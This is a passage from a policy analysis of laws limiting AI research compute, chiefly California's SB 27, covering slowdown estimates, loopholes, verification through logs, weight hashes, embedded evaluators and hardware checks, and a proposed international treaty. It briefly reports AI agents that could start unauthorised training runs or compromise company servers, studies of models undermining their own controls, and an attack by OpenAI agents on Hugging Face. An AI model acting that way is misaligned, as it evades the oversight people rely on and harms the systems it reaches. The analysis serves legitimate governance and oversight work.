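When the AI Futures Project modelled the 70/25/5 rule, it assumed that the rule would begin once AI could fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. It also assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing power would, in effect giving the company 10 per cent for capabilities.

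A 10 per cent cap would be a 6.4-fold cut for a company that would otherwise spend 64 per cent of its computing power on research, as in Larsen and Dean's example. If AI does all the research and the cut applies equally to agents and experiments, research effort also falls 6.4-fold. Under the growth equation, the growth rate of software then falls by a factor of roughly 6.4^λ, where λ describes how much extra effort helps. The table also covers a 15 per cent cap, the level in Larsen and Dean's main estimate.

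| How many times slower software improves | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 64% to 15% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Cut from 64% to 10% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

A 6.4-fold cut therefore makes progress less than 6.4 times slower if λ is below 1, because the last experiments a company adds contribute less than the first. In one of the AI Futures Project's examples, getting from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything takes a company a year and a half at full speed, and would take six years at a quarter of that speed. The calculation holds the number of chips constant, so a company that kept buying them would get there sooner. It also doesn't account for the company's training runs being smaller, which would slow it further.

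Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. This is consistent with a threefold slowdown if the company would otherwise have needed six months, because the same work would then take eighteen. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use it to put more lasting rules in place.

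Capping research at a fixed share of computing power causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, whereas the nine-month age rule slows companies more once their models are very capable. Starting the cap later would concentrate its effect on the more dangerous period. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should apply by about the time of the Automated Coder milestone, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now. The Institute for Progress (IFP) favours waiting until automated research passes a threshold of serious risk. Government incentives would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff into serving customers, new applications or safety.

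All these estimates of delay depend heavily on the model behind them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model and finds that changing one of them could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A delay estimated by comparing two runs with otherwise identical settings is less sensitive to such changes than a date is, but it still depends on how fast research would have gone without the cap.

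Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the computing power for safety should come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a regulator can take it from customers instead, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving enough computing power from customers to safety early on reduces it to 51 per cent. The best rule that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point. But the regulator can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, so the result does not apply to longer slowdowns. The model also assumes that extra computing power for safety research lowers risk at a predictable rate. If safety researchers mainly need time to study each new model and see how it behaves in use, computing power taken from customers would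 help them much less.

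## What a legal limit has to define

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would combine a research compute cap with a waiting period. To apply either, officials and courts would have to decide which companies the law covers, what counts as a new model, what counts as research, and how to measure computing power.

Attorney General Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, wrote the most detailed analysis. Most of their criticisms are that the bill may be too weak.

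### The terms of SB 27

From 1 April 2027, a covered company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, meaning work on the most capable models. Training models, conducting experiments and running research agents would all count towards the cap.

The waiting period would start whenever the company changed a frontier model's weights. During that period, the company could train the model further, test it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. But it could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to "materially improve" the design or training of frontier models.

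Both limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier research in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Focal News, Becker said the bill would cover the five companies moving fastest but did not name them.

Each of these companies would publish a monthly report on what its models can do and how it divides its computing power. The report would also include a survey of staff on how much AI speeds up their work, the kind of evidence that METR found weak at Anthropic.

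From July 2027, the bill would also let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, slow AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI*, a second Focal News report (2026), lists restrictions on the use of AI to automate AI research among these powers. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The office would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

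Lifland and colleagues write that independent verification of the reports would become compulsory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the companies itself. White and Focal News both mention verification but not the delay.

The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply, and could seek a fine for each day of each violation. The maximum fine is $1 million or a percentage of the company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. There are no criminal penalties.

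The bill leaves blank the cap, the length of the waiting period and the percentage of revenue used to set fines. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is more than a third of a $1 billion research budget but less than 2 per cent of a $20 billion one. If the legislature set the percentage at 0.1 per cent, a company with $40 billion in revenue could face a fine of $40 million a day.

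The separate moratorium bill, SB 11, is apparently the one by Senator Jerry McNerney that Focal News describes as a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement.

### Which companies to cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already sets a threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to JD Supra, it places extra duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the revenue test, set at $100 million, as a way to avoid overburdening start-ups.

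SB 27 replaces revenue with research spending. This would cover a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. But someone has to decide which spending counts as frontier research, while revenue can be read from a company's accounts.

Lifland and colleagues warn that only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion threshold. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on research, including $2.2 billion on experiments with smaller models. Its frontier spending is $800 million, so neither the cap nor the waiting period applies. Companies already test many ideas on small models first, so some could get below the threshold with little change to their work.

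The existing law, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the state's technology department to consider whether a definition lets a company tell in advance if the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A limit on training FLOP does fairly well on the first two, because a company plans the size of a training run before it starts. The $1 billion test does worse on the third, because an outsider can't easily see how a company divides its research budget between large and small models.

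Any fixed FLOP threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. SB 27's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover even more. The spending test keeps the threshold from covering every small company that trains such a model.

### When a model is new

SB 27 counts the wait from the last change to the weights, which avoids the need to decide when training has finished. But the rule treats all changes alike. A company that makes a small correction to stop a model giving dangerous advice has to restart the wait, just as it would after months of further training. Its researchers might keep using the uncorrected version in the meantime.

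A company can also improve a model without changing its weights, by writing better instructions for it, giving it new tools or letting several copies check one another's work. Under a law that counts only changes to weights, a model could finish its wait and then quickly become much better at research. But if the law counted every improvement to the surrounding software, the wait might never end, because engineers change that software all the time.

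Lifland and colleagues are more concerned about the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could use a new small model for research while its larger ones are delayed.

The table shows roughly how long it takes before a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches an older, larger one. Each column uses a different doubling time for the efficiency of training methods. Nine months is close to the figure Davidson used in 2023, and 4.5 months is the estimate Chan and colleagues used. The last column shows the result if AI has since doubled that pace.

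| Computing used to train the older model | Doubling every 9 months | Every 4.5 months | Every 2.25 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 30 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 51 months | 25 months | 13 months |

Lifland and colleagues think an exempt model can probably already catch up with an older model above the threshold within several months. This requires either very fast progress or an older model that is not far above the threshold. Catching up would take longer if, as some research suggests, better methods help small models less than large ones. It would take less time if the company trained the small model on a large model's answers, and the law would then have to specify whether the large model's computing counts towards the small one's total.

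Even if the exemption makes little difference in 2027, it will weaken the waiting period more each year. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it. If the legislature removed it without replacing it, a new spam filter might have to wait as long as a new frontier model. A threshold based on capability, like the minimum level in Wang's proposal, would not become outdated in the same way, but someone would have to measure capability.

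### Research and ordinary work

The same AI agent may write code for both a customer app and model training, and some of its work serves both purposes. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to speed up the program that answers customers' questions, and the model finds a faster way to do a calculation that training also uses. The engineer asked for product work, but copying the code into the company's training program would improve its training process.

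Whether that breaks the rule depends on what "materially" means. If a court set the threshold for a material gain at 5 per cent, a company could legally make fifteen improvements of 4 per cent each, which together would make its training 1.8 times as efficient. The company also may not know how large a gain is until it has tried the code.

The rule Lifland and colleagues describe lists permitted uses and describes forbidden ones, but some uses are in neither group. An accountant who asks the new model to check an invoice is not training it, testing it, serving customers or doing safety work, but is not doing AI research either. If the company may do only what is listed, the accountant has to wait. If it may do anything the law does not forbid, the accountant can go ahead, but an engineer can also claim that training code is for a product. Lifland and colleagues think the definition is good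 but may need more detail before anyone can enforce it.

A narrower rule could bar the model from the systems where a company keeps its training code. An auditor could check the model's access more easily than an engineer's intentions. But an engineer could paste the code into another system and ask the model for help there, and the rule would also block harmless questions about how the code works.

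The cap raises the same problem, because a company has to decide how much of its agents' work is research. Suppose internal agents use 10 per cent of a company's computing power and the cap is 15 per cent. If all the agents' work counts, 5 per cent is left for training and experiments. If only half counts, 10 per cent is left, so the company can run twice as many experiments.

The law must also define whose research counts towards a developer's cap. A start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without waiting, and that work would not count. Lifland and colleagues worry that the developer would then obtain the results, for instance by licensing them or buying the start-up. The legislature could treat any research that a developer pays for as the developer's own. That would cover contracts agreed in advance, but not a discovery that an independent start-up makes and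 sells later.

### Work that improves both safety and capability

The waiting period exempts safety and security work, and the emergency office could require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to it. According to Data Governance Signal, the monthly reports would list risk mitigation separately from research and development. If the cap also exempts risk mitigation, a company that relabels a research project as safety work can use its newest model on it, keep its research allowance for other projects, and get closer to any required minimum.

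A company could often truthfully describe work that also improves its models' capabilities as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. A team that writes difficult tests of a model's hacking ability can pass them to another team as training exercises. If security staff use the new model to search training code for weaknesses, they will probably also find ordinary errors that slow training down.

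A definition based on purpose would let all three projects count as safety work and depend heavily on what staff wrote in their plans. A definition based on effects, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would count them all as capabilities research. The law could instead split each mixed project between the two categories, for example half and half. That would be simple to apply but would give every company a reason to add a little safety work to a large capabilities project.

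Another difficulty is that a company can meet a required minimum by wasting computing power. Running the same safety test a thousand times uses as much computing power as running a thousand different tests, but the company learns much less from it. A minimum therefore works only if someone also judges the quality of the work, which takes more expertise than checking a percentage.

### How to count computing power

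Lifland and colleagues report that SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. They expect companies to measure operations and assign chips to tasks in whatever way makes their research share look smallest. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this.

Suppose a company has 100,000 older chips, which can each do 300 trillion operations a second and draw 400 watts, and 100,000 newer ones, which can each do 1,000 trillion and draw 700 watts. It uses one set for research and the other to serve customers. Its research runs the chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, but serving customers runs them at only 10 per cent because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

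| Way of measuring the research share | Research on older chips | Research on newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50% | 50% |
| Electricity | 36% | 64% |
| Operations possible at peak speed | 23% | 77% |
| Operations actually performed | 55% | 93% |

Part of the difference between the two columns is real, because researchers with older chips can do less. But the difference between 23 and 55 per cent in the first column comes entirely from the method. Although both methods count operations, a company with a cap of 30 per cent could be well within the limit under one method and far over it under the other, with the same allocation of chips.

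The number format matters too. Many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. Suppose a company splits its operations equally between research and customers. If it then doubles the customer half by switching that work to 8-bit numbers, research falls from 50 to 33 per cent of the total, even though the researchers can do as much as before. A company could also raise the total by running models for customers who barely need them.

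The emergency office could prevent most of this by publishing one method, with a fixed value for each type of chip. Companies could no longer choose the calculation that suited them best, but the office would have to update its list whenever a new chip appeared. Any single value would also favour some companies, since a chip that is excellent for training may be mediocre for serving customers. A slightly unfair method that everyone has to use still seems better than letting each company choose its own, because the regulator could compare the results.

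### Whether it would come in time

California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A faster start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the budget or an executive order. The new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, so the legislature would have less than three months to fill in the blanks in SB 27 and pass it before its planned start.

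Lifland and colleagues fear that even April may be too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by May 2027, and the other members who wrote the analysis have median dates later that year. If the bill took the ordinary route and came into force in January 2028, that would be after all of those dates. The emergency office would get its wider powers only in July 2027, which is also after Kokotajlo's date. These forecasts are unusually early, and slower progress would leave more time.

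Lifland and colleagues estimate that the bill might gain about a year, "quite optimistically". Their analysis assumes that companies use older models during the wait, so the estimate depends on closing the loophole for small models.

Larsen and Dean also estimated a delay of a year for a 15 per cent cap alone, starting in January 2027. The waiting period should add to that, because in the earlier illustration a short wait causes about the same delay whether research starts fast or slow. The more cautious figure for the whole bill is reasonable because the bill would take effect later, its cap might be looser than 15 per cent, and companies would have several ways around it.

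Federal law could also override the bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would have set aside state laws on AI development for three years. Moses expects any binding state requirement to meet federal resistance, since a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws. Bonta said he was not counting on Congress to pass a law like SB 27.

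### Support and objections

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 as a bill that could seriously slow progress on capabilities. He reads it as allowing the state to go beyond the cap and the waiting period to set full speed limits, and even absolute limits on how capable models may become. A year earlier he would not have supported such a bill, because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. People who consider that unlikely have little reason to support the bill, since it could still be implemented poorly.

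Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also supports the bill, from what he has heard of it, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back it. These are personal views. Another OpenAI employee, who writes under the name Roon, supports other parts of the bill but worries about capping the share of computing power used for research.

A fractional cap favours companies with large businesses. At 15 per cent, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, while one with 200,000 could use only 30,000. The smaller company might have better ideas and stronger safety practices, but it could not catch up without finding more customers to justify more chips. A fixed ceiling would give both companies the same limit, but it would cut the larger company's research much more.

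Mowshowitz also expects opponents to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. He replies that the restrictions fall only on those companies and would put them at a disadvantage. That answer is convincing for small rivals, which the bill exempts, but less so for a company just below the $1 billion threshold, which would face both limits as soon as it grew large enough to compete.

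### Precise rules and official judgement

The more precisely a law defines what it forbids, the easier it is for a company to stay just outside the definition. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is clear, and a company can plan around it years in advance. A ban on anything that "materially" improves training is harder to plan around, but it may deter an engineer from using a new model to fix a customer's problem. It also leaves officials and courts to decide what the law means, perhaps long after the research is done.

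California has tried different ways to keep its definitions up to date. SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let a state body change the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, but an annual cycle is slow when training methods may double in efficiency two or three times a year.

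SB 27 puts its thresholds in the statute and lets the emergency office adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. The office could tighten the limits if companies found ways around them, or relax them if they blocked too much useful work. But if it cannot also change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, even a one-year waiting period would not affect research with exempt models. The legislature could let the office lower that threshold within a range set by law, as long as it published its reasons. That would give officials more power over small developers, though the $1 billion spending test would still protect most of them.

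## Checking that a laboratory keeps to the limit

Under SB 27, companies would report each month how they divide their computing power, but for the first eighteen months no outsider would have to verify the reports. Outsiders could not verify them from public information alone, because the chips, records and unreleased models are all inside the company. How much an inspector would have to see depends on the kind of limit.

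| Limit | What an inspector has to establish | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the size of a training run | How many operations one large run took | Lowest |
| Waiting period: start date | When a model's weights last changed | Low |
| Research compute cap | What the company used its chips for | High |
| Waiting period: use of the model | Which model did which work, and whether it was research | Higher |
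| Ban on a kind of research | What people and AI agents are trying to discover, on any hardware | Highest |

A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. From outside the building, a chip running a five-minute experiment looks like one answering customers' questions, and a company can run thousands of these experiments a day.

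A research compute cap tolerates small errors. If an auditor misjudges 2 per cent of the chip time, the company's research share is wrong by at most two percentage points. Small errors matter more under a waiting period because it forbids any use of the new model for capabilities research, and one good answer about a failing training run could be more useful than a thousand routine ones. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model did counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible "with some iteration".

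### Compute logs

The software that assigns jobs to chips normally keeps a log, which an auditor can use to check a cap. The auditor can add up the hours in the log and compare the total with the number of chips the company owns.

The two totals will not match exactly, because some chips are always idle. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and lists 7 per cent as idle, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. If those 7,000 chips were in fact running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations a month and reach SB 27's threshold for a frontier model in about six weeks. The auditor therefore needs a second measurement that does not depend on the log. Electricity use would work, because 7,000 busy chips draw about 5 megawatts and idle ones draw far less.

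A log is less reliable about the purpose of a job, because the company's staff or agents supply the label. An auditor can check the labels by examining a random sample of the jobs labelled as product work. If 5 per cent of those jobs are really research, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the share is 1 per cent, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes work however many jobs the company runs, but they assume that the log is complete and that the auditor can recognise research.

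A company that cannot tell how its chips are being used could exceed a cap by accident and honestly report that it had complied. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues warned that AI agents could start unauthorised training runs, or compromise a company's servers so that staff no longer knew what code was running. They recommended tools that detect serious misuse of computing power even when the agents try to defeat them.

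### Fingerprints of model weights

The hashes in Wang's scheme would establish when a model's weights last changed. They rely on ordinary cryptography and cost almost nothing. The scheme mainly lacks an official body to receive the filings.

To check which model the researchers are using, the auditor has to compare the filed hashes with the weights loaded on the research servers, often enough that the company can't easily switch models between checks. The AI Futures Project suggests developing two kinds of software that could help. One relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the program running in it. The other is a zero-knowledge proof, which could let a company prove that a model had completed its waiting period without revealing anything else about it.

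The group expects that a company could defeat such tools only by tampering with the machines in its own data centres, and thinks such tampering is unlikely. It considers auditors inside the company sufficient for a domestic law and treats the software as an extra safeguard.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. They would also miss a breach of a waiting period, which would consist of using the model inside the company. In the September essay, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and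 compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

METR's access to Anthropic has grown quickly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work.

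Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic had a broader right over METR's assessment of research speed at the company, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on the missing evidence.

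That assessment suggests what evaluators could learn when checking a speed limit. Brinsa reports that one of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. An inspector checking a waiting period would need this date, and outsiders cannot work it out for a model the company never releases. The date is not quite enough, because a small team could start using a model for research before most employees get it. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

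The redactions have already caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the objection applied only to publication, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne seems right on this point, since a regulator can act on evidence without publishing it. A law could settle the matter in advance by giving a named body the right to see everything in confidence.

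Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators are narrower and rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially.

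Gyges wrote before the six evaluators started, but the point about authority still applies. The evaluators can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, which might embarrass the company into keeping it, but they cannot order the company to stop. A company under enough pressure from its rivals could also end the arrangement. Embedded evaluators are therefore a good way to check whether a company is complying, but only a law can require it to keep them.

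### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
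- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

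None of these tasks includes checking how OpenAI divides its computing power or which models its researchers use, but the assessors will see some of the material needed for such a check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms of access that cover model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem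 able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step with credible partners, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

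### Employees who report a breach

Employees often know things that logs don't record, such as a manager telling a team to describe a research project as product work. A company cheating on a large scale would need many of them to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a division of computing power, if the government imposed harsh penalties.

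California's SB 53 already protects employees who report certain catastrophic risks, but exceeding a research allowance by a few percentage points might not qualify. OpenAI's present rules would also discourage employees from reporting to Apollo, because the company would have to know if an unapproved employee went to the evaluators.

Automation will make employee reporting a weaker check. Any of a hundred engineers working on a training run may object to it, but if three people and several thousand agents do the same work, far fewer people know enough to report anything. A regulator that relies on employees today should expect to need other evidence by the time the limit matters most.

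### AI auditors that forget

AI auditors could read millions of agent sessions, which is more than a few human auditors can manage. They could also protect a company's secrets better than human auditors, who can't forget the code they have read. The AI Futures Project notes that an operator can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory when the work is finished. The auditor could read a company's training code, report only whether the company had complied, and keep nothing that might help a competitor.

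The AI auditor's errors could make its results hard to use. Suppose agents carry out a million sessions a day, 1 per cent of them break the rule, and the auditor correctly classifies 95 per cent of both the breaches and the innocent sessions. It would flag 9,500 breaches and 49,500 innocent sessions, so only 16 per cent of the flagged sessions would be breaches. People would have to check a sample of them before the regulator could act. The auditor would be better at detecting changes in the total number of flagged sessions, such as a sudden doubling after a new model appeared.

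Someone also has to choose the auditing model. A model from the company under inspection may share the faults of the agents it is checking, but the company will worry about its secrets if the model comes from a competitor. Governments and companies have yet to work out the details, and the AI Futures Project lists doing so among the preparations they should make now.

### Measurement in chips and networks

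All the methods so far depend on some cooperation from the company or its staff. If governments did not trust each other, inspectors would want measurements from the hardware. Scher describes several ways to get them, all at an early stage of research.

Ideally, chips would report their own workloads in detail. Today's chips are not secure enough for this, because their owner might be a state with the skill and time to tamper with them.

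Inspectors could instead limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips. In a common way of training a large model, each group processes different data and then exchanges its updates with the others after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, one exchange takes about five and a half hours, and a large run needs many thousands of them. Answering customers needs only a few bytes per token, so the same link can carry more than two million tokens a second.

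A slow link therefore blocks large training runs without affecting ordinary service. It does little to enforce a research compute cap or a waiting period, because a small experiment fits inside one group of chips, and an agent doing research generates tokens just as a customer's chatbot does. Scher also doubts whether the limits would still work if developers became better at training across distant machines.

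In a third approach, the owner hands over a record of what the chips did, and inspectors rerun a small, randomly chosen part of the work elsewhere to see whether they get the same result. This can confirm that a declared job took place, but it gives no information about chips the owner never declared. Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that record the traffic between machines. The AI Futures Project warns that careless use of taps could expose customers' private conversations.

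### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most demanding plan for verification comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development until people know how to do it safely, potentially for decades. The agreement would have to cover every country, since developers outside it would otherwise catch up. People could keep using safe existing AI systems.

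The treaty prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the size at which SB 27 begins to apply. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The ban is strict by present standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models already behind the leaders, took about four and five times the permitted amount, respectively.

To enforce this, the coalition would track the world's AI chips. Nobody could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, enough to break the rule on approval, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, enough to train a prohibited model.

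New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher estimates, with some uncertainty, that about three factories make the central component of nearly all new chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. Large data centres that hold existing chips are visible, and companies often boast about them. To find smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on compulsory registration, police work, intelligence and whistleblowers. A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could also demand an inspection, as countries can under the treaty on chemical weapons. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites, and the coalition would develop tamper-resistant chips that need fewer visits.

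### A ban on research

Limits on chips would not stop algorithmic progress. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study would have been possible with eight H100s, and the treaty lets anyone have 16 without monitoring. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

Scher admits that this part looks hard to verify and calls it one of the plan's weak points. Counting chips would not reveal a researcher working out a better training method on paper, and the first test may need only a few hours on ordinary hardware. Inspectors would have to find out what people are working on. They could interview researchers, review the projects of companies and universities, or look for specialists who have stopped publishing. They would use tips from colleagues and intelligence agencies to decide where to look.

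Governments already prohibit some research, and Scher and colleagues want the coalition to draw on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. These precedents help show that a ban is legally possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would work. Scher notes that governments run nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies do most AI development, and that the same AI advance is often both useful and dangerous. Making a nerve agent also requires particular materials, which an inspector can look for.

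Checking what people are working on intrudes on their privacy even when they have done nothing wrong. An inspector who wants to rule out forbidden research has to read code, notes and perhaps messages, most of which concern something else. If the inspector represents another country, the inspection could expose a company's trade secrets or a government's military secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information and that the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk of abuse is lower than on the present course.

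How much the ban would restrict scientific freedom depends on how broadly the coalition defines the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be as narrow as possible, but even a narrow one would affect researchers outside the companies that are trying to build superintelligence. A statistician who finds a faster way to fit large models to medical data may have found a better way to train language models. Work on training across slow connections would let universities pool their small clusters, but it would also undermine limits on the links between chips, so the ban might well cover it. Researchers who were unsure what was banned would probably avoid whole subjects, including some safety research. A narrower definition would allow more of this work, but inspectors would have to understand each project well enough to tell whether it was banned.

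The ban can be useful without perfect enforcement. A secret group that discovered a better method would still need many chips to apply it at scale, and the coalition would be watching the large clusters. This protection weakens as methods improve, because each discovery reduces the number of chips that a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that further advances could make it less effective. They accept that the political will does not yet exist.

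## Where the work goes when one company or country slows down

When a company stops one kind of research, its staff and chips usually move to other work, and its competitors carry on. How much time a slowdown gains therefore depends on what the company does instead and on how much everyone else relies on its progress. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down twice without any law requiring it.

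### OpenAI's two pauses

Soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each one before restarting it. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks.

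Smaller training runs and tests continued, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work did too. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures. Any delay to GPT-6 Astra itself was probably short, since OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

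The safeguards that OpenAI added may slow it more than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring a model at work takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work itself. With a fixed number of chips, it can do about 17 per cent less of the monitored work, equivalent to stopping that work for two months a year. The overhead varies a lot between jobs and OpenAI can buy more chips, but the overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does.

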